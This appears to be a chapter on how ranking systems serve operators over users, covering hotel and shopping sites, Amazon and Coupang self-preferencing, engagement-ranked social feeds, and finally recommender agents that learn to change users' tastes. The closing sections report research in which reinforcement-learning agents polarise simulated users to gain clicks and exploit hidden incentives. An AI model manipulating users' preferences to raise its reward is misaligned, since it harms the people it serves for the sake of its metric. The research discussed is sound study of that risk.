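Users who are poorly served can leave, which gives the site a reason to consider their benefit as well as its commission. Suppose that each euro of benefit a traveller gets today brings the site k euros of later commission, because satisfied guests come back. The site then compares 5 + 20k for hotel A with 12 + 17k for hotel B, and it lists A first only if k is above 7/3. Each euro of benefit would therefore have to bring in more than €2.33 of later commission, which is a high threshold. The traveller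 would also have to notice that she had been poorly served, and one who books hotel B and has a pleasant weekend never finds out that A would have suited her slightly better.

The economist Changhwa Lee describes a tighter limit on an intermediary that sells recommendations. Only the intermediary knows how well the products match the consumer, but it can't make her buy, so its recommendations have to be informative enough for her to follow them. Suppose, for example, that the traveller could book a chain hotel she knows, with a net benefit of €15. The site's best match would give her €20 and its most lucrative hotel €8. If the site recommends the lucrative hotel to a share x of travellers, and they can't tell which kind of recommendation they have received, following the advice is worth 20 − 12x on average. That beats the chain hotel as long as x is below 5/12, so the site can give poor advice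 to about four travellers in ten before they would do better to ignore it. A rival site whose advice is worth €18 would lower the limit to one in six.

Peitz and Sobolev (2022), in *Inflated Recommendations*, reach a similar conclusion about a monopolist that recommends its own product to people with different tastes. Under certain conditions, the monopolist profits from sometimes recommending a purchase that lowers overall welfare. The result also holds when an intermediary makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the price. In their model, a rule against such recommendations may raise welfare or may backfire.

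Hotels can also bypass the site by selling rooms directly. *Selling on Recommender Platforms* (Karle, Preuss and Reisinger, 2026) models sellers that take both routes into account when they set prices. A platform in this position should combine better recommendations with lower commission rates, because both affect what sellers charge. Karle and colleagues also find that capping commissions or making direct sales easier can reduce consumer surplus by distorting those pricing incentives. A cap should reduce the bias that enters the score through β, because it shrinks the differences in commission that the operator can pursue, but the prices sellers set in response can undo the gain.

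### Hotel sites, sponsored listings and music

Trivago, a hotel comparison site, earns a fee from booking sites when someone clicks on their offers, and it had advertised itself as a way to find the cheapest price for a room. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had misled consumers, because its algorithm gave significant weight to the size of that fee. In about two thirds of listings, the most prominent offer was more expensive than another offer for the same hotel. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. A more expensive offer sometimes includes breakfast or free cancellation, so the two-thirds figure overstates how often travellers were worse off choosing it.

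In *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, Matthias Hunold, Reinhold Kesler and Ulrich Laitenberger (2020) found that a hotel ranked better on a booking site when its prices on other channels were higher. This is consistent with sites demoting hotels whose lower prices elsewhere would cost the sites commissions. But the data are observational, and ranking hotels purely by their chance of being booked on the site might produce the same pattern, because people who see a lower price on the hotel's own page book there.

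Paid placement is common in online shops and moves products well up the search results. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) found that sponsored products appeared about seven places higher than others in the same search, and still 6.6 places higher than products with similar prices, reviews and delivery terms. In searches that returned at least one of Amazon's own brands, 23 percent of the other products were sponsored.

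Music services face the same choice over costs. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so the service keeps more of it when she listens to music with a lower royalty. Through Spotify's Discovery Mode, which has run since 2020, record companies can in effect bid for rank by accepting a lower royalty on certain streams, where Spotify's algorithm then makes their chosen songs more likely to appear. *Playlisting Favorites* (Luis Aguiar, Joel Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel, 2021) tested whether Spotify favoured the major record companies on its New Music Friday playlists, and found that curators instead ranked songs from independent labels higher than their later success justified. Because people compiled those playlists and the test covered label size, not royalty cost, it leaves open whether Spotify's algorithms favour cheaper music.

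### Where Amazon's own brands appear

An operator that owns a product keeps the whole retail margin on it, which may be far more than the commission on another seller's product. Treating its own products better than comparable rival products is called self-preferencing. Economists have studied this most closely at Amazon, which sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics and Solimo, alongside other sellers' goods.

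For the 2023 paper, Farronato and colleagues recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. The resulting data cover 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people. Because the shoppers ran their own searches, the results included any personalisation, which a program searching from a blank account would miss.

Amazon brands made up only 1.3 percent of all results, and four in five searches returned none. When they appeared, their average position was 33rd, compared with 43rd for other products. They were cheaper, at $26 on average against $38, and had more than twice as many customer ratings, both of which would help them rank higher under a neutral rule. The researchers therefore compared products within the same search, then controlled for price, ratings, delivery, stock and how closely the product's title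 matched the search words.

| Comparison | Advantage of Amazon brands | Advantage of sponsored products |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same search | 6.2 places | 7.1 places |
| Also allowing for product features | 3.8 places | 6.6 places |
| The same, without special panels such as "Highly Rated" | 3.2 places | 6.0 places |
| The same, only searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.9 places | 8.3 places |
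| Extra chance of appearing in the top ten, allowing for features | 2.8 points | 9.8 points |

Amazon's brands thus got 30 to 60 percent as much prominence as products whose sellers had paid for it. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, had no clear advantage over obscure ones, so brand recognition doesn't account for this.

The comparison can't show why Amazon's brands ranked higher. Amazon has data that the researchers lack on how often people who see a product click on it and buy it. If shoppers buy Amazon Basics batteries more often than the price and ratings suggest, a ranking built to predict purchases would put them near the top without any rule favoring Amazon's own brands. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this and say their findings don't necessarily mean that the higher ranking leaves shoppers worse off.

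The size of the advantage also depends on how one measures it. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) reports that the economist Joel Waldfogel found Amazon's products ranked an average of 24 places above similar listings from other sellers. The gap narrowed after the European Commission designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023. Shoppers' tastes are an unlikely explanation for the change, since they had no reason to shift when the Commission acted. Pires et al. also describe an objection from Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), who argue that researchers should count a product's total exposure across the site, since shoppers don't see it only in search results.

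### An experiment that hid Amazon's brands

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, the same team (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) studied what shoppers would do without Amazon's brands. They recruited American adults through Facebook between June and October 2023 and had them install the extension, which this time could also remove products from the page. The extension randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw Amazon as usual. For the second, the extension hid Amazon's brands and closed up the gaps. For the third, it hid the same number of randomly chosen products, to separate the effect of losing Amazon's brands from the effect of having fewer options.

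Each participant put six products on a wishlist, one from each of six areas such as health, clothing and electronics. To make the choices matter, the researchers bought one in three participants who finished a random item from their list and gave them what was left of $50. The main data come from 1,549 people who completed their lists. The extension then tracked their browsing for eight weeks.

| Products chosen, in categories with Amazon brands | Amazon as usual | Amazon brands hidden | Random products hidden |
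|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Average price | $21.16 | $20.58 | $20.67 |
| Average star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Average number of ratings | 27,718 | 19,085 | 26,024 |
| Eligible for Amazon's Prime delivery | 74% | 72% | 76% |

People who couldn't see Amazon's brands bought similar products from other brands, and they didn't search more or visit other shops more. Participants later gave the products they had received similar ratings whether or not they had been able to choose an Amazon brand. The only clear difference was that the products bought in place of Amazon's had fewer customer ratings. These products may be less popular because they are worse, or Amazon's brands may have gathered more ratings because Amazon kept showing them and can ask buyers to rate its own products more often.

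Farronato and colleagues used the participants' choices to build a model of demand in which each shopper has her own sensitivity to price and her own liking for Amazon's brands. They then simulated removing those brands, moving everything else up the list and letting the remaining sellers choose new prices. Consumer surplus, which is what people gain from their purchases beyond what they pay, fell by 5.5 percent. About a tenth of the loss came from other sellers raising their prices once a cheap competitor had gone, and the rest came from shoppers losing products that some of them preferred. No category showed a gain, and the loss was largest for acid reducers, batteries, monitor cables and bin bags, and small for umbrellas and laundry detergent.

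In a simulated remedy for self-preferencing, Amazon's brands stayed on sale but moved down to the positions that their features, or their average appeal to shoppers, would justify. Consumer surplus fell slightly, because a sizeable minority of shoppers like these brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

For example, suppose that 20 shoppers in 100 would each gain €3 from seeing Amazon's batteries first, and the other 80 would each lose 50 cents by scrolling past them. Keeping the batteries on top yields a net gain of €20, even though it leaves 80 shoppers worse off. But an independent adviser would put the batteries first for only the 20 who benefit, which would serve shoppers better than putting them first or lower down for everyone. A finding that demotion brings no gain is therefore much weaker than a finding that Amazon's order serves shoppers best.

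Both results depend on assumptions that the experiment didn't test. The researchers set average price sensitivity so that a 1 percent price rise reduces a product's sales by 5 percent, a value that fits the profit margins Amazon sellers report. Models of this kind also usually include a random personal liking for each product, so almost any extra option has value to someone. This makes an estimated loss more likely when products are removed. A loss isn't guaranteed, because better products could have moved up to fill the space, a possibility that Farronato and colleagues checked. Participants in the survey valued an Amazon brand at $1.75 less, on average, than a comparable $25 product from another maker, and the estimated loss comes from the people who differ from this average.

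The sample also matters because the people in it may be unusually fond of Amazon's brands. They all shopped on Amazon at least two or three times a month and used a computer to do so. Still, they rarely bought Amazon's brands, which made up 2.5 percent of the items in their order histories.

The simulation's largest omission is that sellers can change their prices but not their products, and no new seller can enter. A company that expects its batteries to be ranked below Amazon's, however good they are, may never develop a better one, and that loss would not show up in the choices shoppers made in 2023. On the other hand, competition from Amazon's brands may have pushed other makers to improve. Franck and Peitz draw a general distinction between comparisons that hold the market fixed and comparisons that let sellers adjust their prices, their products and their decision to enter. They warn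 that moving from the first to the second can turn an estimated gain into a loss. The Amazon simulation falls between the two because sellers can adjust only their prices. Its results are good evidence that removing Amazon's brands would have hurt some shoppers in the short run, but weak evidence about how years of favoured placement affect a market.

Farronato and colleagues report both findings again in the abstract of the revised paper. Their two universities paid for the research. One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after they had finished the work.

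### Coupang

In June 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), South Korea's competition regulator, announced a fine against Coupang for manipulating search rankings. Coupang is an online shop with 14 million paying members, and like Amazon it both sells goods itself and hosts other sellers. Investigators obtained the company's internal documents, whereas the researchers studying Amazon had to infer a preference from the outside.

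Coupang told shoppers that its default order, the "Coupang Ranking", followed objective criteria such as sales and user preference. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined '140 Billion+α' for Manipulating Search Rankings to Promote Own Products* reports the KFTC's finding that, from February 2019, Coupang used three algorithms to fix at least 64,250 of its own products at the top of the results. Only 5,592 of these carried Coupang's own brands. The other 58,658 were other companies' goods that Coupang had bought to resell, so Coupang favoured its own stock regardless of brand.

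One of the algorithms, called Product Promotion, put chosen products in the top three places. In an internal test in the second quarter of 2019, total sales of those products rose by 76 percent. Operators rarely disclose such measurements. This one covers only the promoted products, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from other sellers on the site and how much from extra shopping. Another internal document described the purpose as improving gross profit, which makes it an unusually direct record of an operator raising β.

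The regulator also objected to employees' reviews of Coupang's own-brand products. It counted 72,614 reviews by 2,297 employees on at least 7,342 products, with an average score of 4.8 out of 5. Ratings influence both shoppers and the ranking, so a favourable review could help a product in two ways. Coupang forbade the other sellers on its site to review their own goods and called the practice a serious illegal act.

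Coupang disputes the findings. The newspaper report *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results* records the company's reply that its own brands ranked higher because customers preferred them, and that employee reviews were lawful marketing. Customer preference is also the explanation that the Amazon study couldn't rule out. It is harder to defend for a product that an algorithm had fixed in one of the top three places, since a fixed place no longer depends on what customers do.

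The fine rose from a provisional 140 billion won to 162.8 billion because the regulator added about eleven months of sales to the calculation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang*. In May 2025 prosecutors indicted Coupang on a narrower case. The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Indicts Coupang for Manipulating PB Product Search Rankings* reports that they accused Coupang of adjusting or fixing the ranks of 51,300 products about 160,000 times between March 2019 and November 2024, partly by raising the products' base scores by up to half. For some algorithms, they found too little evidence that Coupang had deliberately ranked its own goods in a way that contradicted what it told consumers. They brought no charges over the reviews because they couldn't show that employees had been made to write favourable ones to influence the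 ranking.

The courts have so far decided only what happens while the appeal continues. Coupang (2026) told investors in its first-quarter report that the Seoul High Court suspended the regulator's corrective orders in October 2024 but refused to suspend the fine, and that the Supreme Court rejected the regulator's challenge to the suspension in February 2025. Coupang has therefore had to pay the fine, in instalments due to end in June 2026, while the order to change its conduct is on hold. The criminal trial has begun, and the maximum penalty is about $200,000.

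A ruling about Naver, which runs a price comparison service, now bears on Coupang's appeal. The KFTC fined Naver 26.6 billion won in 2021 for changing its ranking algorithm (IFLR, *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*). On 16 October 2025, Korea's Supreme Court overturned the judgment against Naver and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court (Supreme Court of Korea, 2025). Coupang's lawyers argued at a hearing in April 2026 that this ruling undermined the legal basis of Coupang's fine (Wooyoung Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over scope of Naver ruling in appeal; employee testifies*).

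By the June hearing, the central question had become whether a shop's ranking should reflect its business judgment or a product's objective quality (Lee, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, 2026). The regulator has a difficult argument on that question, because no ranking is neutral and every shop decides what to promote. Its case is stronger on deception, because Coupang had told shoppers what the order was based on, and someone who believes a list follows other customers' preferences will treat the top product as their recommendation. The lawsuit over the fine was still under way on 28 August 2026 (Financial News, *Coupang, Already Under Repeated KFTC Scrutiny, Faces Court Battle Over '7-Day Notice'*, 2026).

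## Ranking for engagement

A hotel site can build its commission into the score because it knows what each booking will earn. People read a social media feed for free, and its operator earns money by showing them advertisements between the posts, so its income depends on how long they stay and how much they look at. Advertising brings in the vast majority of social media platforms' revenue, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports that advertisers in 2022 paid about $6.72 per thousand advertisements shown on Facebook in the United States and $1.74 per thousand on Twitter. Most feeds therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning observable activity such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent.

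### How X scores a post

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published ranking code that year. In August 2026 X released a version 10 to 15 times larger, which includes the weights it puts on each prediction (Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carries the report). The agent first gathers a few thousand posts. As X explains in its notes to the code, some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a global pool. For each post, a model then predicts about sixty things this particular user might do, including liking it, replying, copying the link, watching the video, blocking the author and reporting the post. The agent multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

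score = w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + … + w₆₀ × P₆₀

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* takes the weights from the code. The table applies five of them to invented predictions for two posts, one a guide to a walking route and the other a taunt about the user's football team.

| Prediction | Weight | Walking route | Taunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 4% → 0.200 |
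| Chance of copying the link | 20 | 0.2% → 0.040 | 0.1% → 0.020 |
| Seconds spent on the post | 0.004 each | 10 → 0.040 | 20 → 0.080 |
| Chance of a report | −234 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| Sum | | 0.153 | 0.273 |

The taunt ranks first because the user is likely to answer it. It would fall below the walking route only if her chance of reporting it rose above about 1 in 1,400.

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this user will take the action, and doesn't count what other people have already done. After X released the code, many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight is 234 in size and the like weight is 0.5. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the sum without a very large weight.

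The agent then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, which would still leave the taunt ahead at 0.205. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent. The agent selects 50 posts and shows 35. A separate program then inserts advertisements, sometimes moving posts so that an advertisement doesn't appear next to something unsuitable.

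People at X choose the weights, and therefore the ranking's objective. For posts by someone who follows the user back, they raised the reply weight from 5 to 20, which pushes the feed towards conversations between acquaintances. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that operators change such weights often. A published set therefore soon goes out of date.

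### Impulse and second thoughts

An operator who ranks by engagement for the user's benefit has to assume that people's behaviour reflects what they want. Economists use "revealed preferences" for the preferences implied by people's choices and "stated preferences" for those people report when asked. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) attributes the industry's reliance on behaviour to the fact that systems using people's ratings predicted their behaviour less well. That justifies dropping ratings only if behaviour is what systems should predict.

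Suppose a feed has room for one of two clips. A user clicks on a street fight 60 percent of the time, and on reflection each viewing is worth −1 to her. She clicks on a cooking lesson 40 percent of the time, and each viewing is worth +2.

| Clip | Chance of a click | Worth per viewing | Expected worth of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 60% | −1 | −0.6 |
| Cooking lesson | 40% | +2 | +0.8 |

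An agent that maximises clicks shows the fight. Over 100 showings, this gains it 20 extra clicks and leaves the user 140 units worse off. Showing the fight would have been better for her if she had valued it at more than 1.33 per viewing, but the agent can't distinguish the two cases because the clicks are the same in both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the operator to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Every user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. They treat the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves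 on to the next one without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise, the considered self decides.

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

- v is the average worth of an item to her considered self, while it still wants more.
- W is what she would gain by doing something else in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her considered self still wants more.
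- p is the chance that an item draws her impulsively on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this its moreishness.

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she is glad of, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items. After that, impulse holds her for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. If the second line comes out negative, she foresees it and stays away. With W set at 1 and v at 1.5, the formulas give:

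| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her considered interest longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.800 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.900 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same length, but one is worth seven times as much to her as the other. An operator that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p, sessions get longer and its figures improve until her visits are worth nothing to her and she quits "cold turkey".

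Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 times p, moving p from 0 to 0.5 raises her value from 5 to 6 and lengthens the session from 10 items to 11. Her value falls as p rises further, and the longest sessions, at about 18.6 items, are again worth nothing to her.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the operator wants its users to be happy, so the problem they describe doesn't depend on greed. Advertising worsens it by giving the operator a reason not to look for the difference between what engages users and what makes them happy. They also assume that a user judges correctly whether a visit will be worth it. Someone who underestimates her own impulsiveness would keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off. The model leaves out addiction and other lasting changes in taste.

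### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two kinds of preference on a real feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, through each user's browser, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

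The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers on the chronological feed varied.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected were also more partisan than those in the chronological feed and more hostile to the side the reader opposed, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Twitter had found in its own randomised experiments that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. The ranking that kept people on the site longer therefore also showed them more of the kinds of political tweets they said they didn't want.

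Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking for tweets in general, which is evidence against the view that it merely exploits them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated tweets one at a time in a survey, which encourages more reflection than scrolling does.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes similar evidence from a study of 715 X users. The researchers measured each user's values with a standard questionnaire and found that X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. However, a post that conflicts with a user's values isn't necessarily one they would rather not see, because some people want to read their opponents.

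### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how toxic content affects engagement. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension that tracked their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks without telling them. It hid any text that a program predicted more than 30 percent of readers would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed 7 percent of what those users would otherwise have seen.

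Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent. Users saw 27 percent fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. An index combining all engagement measures on the three sites fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The two companies' estimated revenue loss was about $440 across all users, or around a dollar each. A loss of that size per user would be significant for an operator with three billion users.

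Lower engagement could mean that people wanted the toxic posts back or that they had less to provoke them into reacting. A second experiment tested this by showing 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. People also seemed to want more money to read more posts like a hateful one than to read more like a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted. Hateful posts may therefore leave readers worse off even though they attract clicks, while the clicks on posts with bad language come without measurable harm to readers.

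*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), however, reports a similar six-week experiment in which hiding toxic posts made users feel worse. The experiment ran partly during the 2024 American election campaign and hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of its 664 participants. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and their loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding the same share of random posts had no such effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds came mostly from peers, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. A user who stops to read a friend's rude post may value it as news of that friend.

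### Chronological feeds and the case for engagement

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that a feed is no use if nobody opens its posts, and that people use chronological feeds less than ranked ones. Twitter's experiments showed this lower use, and so did a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which also found that chronological feeds had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Engagement scores can also account for dislike. X, for example, gives negative weights to blocks and reports and sometimes puts a survey in the feed.

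These are good arguments against treating a chronological feed as the ideal. They don't show that the extra time is worthwhile, because the second and third feeds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model both keep the user longer than the first. Total time rises whether a user stays to argue with a stranger or to read a good recipe.

A chronological feed may also change things that no single user would notice. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated one for the whole Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The first stage of their model simulates which posts by politicians and news outlets a user sees, and the second simulates whether she retweets them. They fitted the model to the real retweets month by month, then replaced the first stage with a chronological feed.

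| Change per month | Chronological feed | Ranking designed by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets per user | −1.5 | +3.8 |
| Attention diversity (0 to 1) | +0.012 | +0.001 |
| Segregation of audiences | −0.11 | −0.01 |

Attention diversity is the share of accounts among which a user effectively spreads her retweets. Segregation is high when accounts fall into groups whose audiences hardly overlap. When everyone used the chronological feed, attention diversity rose and segregation fell in every run of the simulation, and engagement also rose in about a third of the runs. Even when only a tenth of users switched, segregation fell in 86 percent of runs. The second column shows a ranking that gave less weight to how often an account posts and more to users with different habits. It raised engagement but produced only about a tenth of the chronological feed's improvements in attention diversity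 and segregation.

The simulation probably understates the drawbacks of a chronological feed. Pisani and colleagues assume that people would view as many posts as before, but engagement fell in the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Their model also lets users retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, so its users never discover new accounts. Segregation here refers to who shares an audience with whom, which may change without anyone's opinions changing.

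### Ranking by what users say they want

An operator could instead add an estimate of considered value to the score. For the same two clips, suppose the score is the chance of a click plus λ times the expected considered value to the user. The fight scores 0.6 − 0.6λ and the cooking lesson 0.4 + 0.8λ, so the lesson ranks first when λ is above 1/7. The operator then loses 20 clicks in every 100 showings. Considered value is hard to estimate because few users answer surveys or press "not interested".

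Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person had said they wanted more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one largely fixed this. The pool was small, and Twitter had chosen half of it for engagement, so a real feed could find more tweets from the other side that are civil.

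News feeds may not have to be one-sided. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their choices matched the engagement ranking less closely than a random order did, yet contained a similar amount of material from the other political side.

Asking people for more detail doesn't guarantee a better feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview drew out preferences that participants hadn't thought to write down. They approved the resulting list but didn't prefer the feed built from it. The interview had recorded what they liked but not what mattered most to them, and the researchers have since added a step in which users rank their answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by keeping the posts X has already selected for a user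 and re-ordering them based on her answers to a questionnaire about her values.

A third approach changes the score without asking users anything. Researchers at Northwestern University analysed about 20 million posts over two months to compare three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the last moved down toxic posts and people who post a lot, and moved up posts likely to start a constructive conversation. The last feed cut exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before, according to the university's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

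However, operators earn money from advertising rather than from users' enjoyment, and the 27 percent drop in advertisements seen on Facebook is the best available guide to how much revenue an operator might lose by cleaning up its feed. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, which would recover part of the loss. But the people in that experiment also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. An operator that cleaned up its feed alone would lose some of its users' time, and the advertising that goes with it, to competitors.

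## Agents that learn to change what users want

Feeds that rank by predicted engagement choose posts to suit a user's existing tastes, but over months of use those posts may change her tastes. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a user wants or believes, caused by what an agent showed her. A user who keeps getting recommendations for chess videos may come to love chess, and one whose feed is full of public humiliations may come to enjoy them. Either shift will bring in more clicks if the new taste is easier to serve than the old one, and an agent that learns from clicks may then learn to cause it.

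### Why it can pay to change a user

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in total. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where eating a large pellet earns few points in itself but lets the player eat the ghosts afterwards. The designer decides how much later rewards count by setting a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

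total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The agent optimizes only for the next click when γ = 0 and gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

In a recommender, the user's tastes are a hidden state that the agent's actions can alter. Each recommendation may get a click now, and it may also change the tastes that later clicks depend on. Suppose a video site can show a user one of two kinds of clip, A or B. She clicks on A with probability 0.5, however often she sees it. She clicks on B with probability 0.3 at first, but each showing raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.9.

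| Showing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total expected clicks, always B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Total expected clicks, always A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

An agent that looks one step ahead shows A. An agent that looks ten steps ahead and counts every click equally shows B each time, for an expected 6.9 clicks instead of the 5.0 from showing A. B's expected total is lower than A's at first, equal after the fifth showing and higher from the sixth. If later clicks count for less, B still has the higher weighted total over ten showings as long as the discount factor γ is above about 0.71.

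Nobody at the site has to intend this, since the agent finds by trial and error that continuing to recommend B brings more clicks. This is true whether B is string quartets or conspiracy theories. An operator could also do it on purpose. Sparr trained simulated agents with rewards designed to move people's political opinions.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour user tampering. Their test compares the agent with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real agent is exploiting its influence on the user. The ten-step agent is tampering by this test, because in the imaginary world B would stay at 0.3 and the agent would show A. The definition doesn't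 require harm, so a music site that learns to build up a user's taste for string quartets is tampering too.

They then trained an agent on five simulated users. It recommended 30 posts to one user at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 percent chance. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward each action will lead to.

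With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their political preferences. For the next quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and for the rest it showed them left-wing posts, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. No post could change the centrist user's preferences, so the agent mostly showed her centrist posts. It followed the same strategy with partisan users who were not included in its training.

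The simulation shows that a standard method can find such a strategy where one exists. It provides little evidence about how often one exists in real feeds, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that made polarising users increase the reward. The agent also gained little from polarising users, since a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first ten posts, and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned a similar reward. Yet the agent settled on polarising users each time the researchers retrained it. An operator might therefore be able to avoid tampering with little loss of reward, but it wouldn't learn this by monitoring the reward.

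### Looking only one step ahead

Making an agent maximize only the next click removes its incentive to change users' tastes, but it can still change them as a side effect of trying out recommendations. After three experimental showings of B, the user clicks on it with probability 0.6, and a one-step agent that keeps its estimates up to date will show B from then on. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models this kind of interaction using contextual bandits, which learn from each response but assume that tastes stay fixed, even though their recommendations are changing those tastes.

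The incentive can also return. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that an agent judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by altering its users' interests or driving away users who are hard to predict. Such an incentive is hidden when the agent learns as though the incentive didn't exist, and designers often rely on a short horizon to hide it.

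Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game that an agent plays against its past self. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. An agent that considers only the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training such agents almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn side by side and the training program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents now often cooperated, because those that had been cooperating had higher scores when the program chose which to copy.

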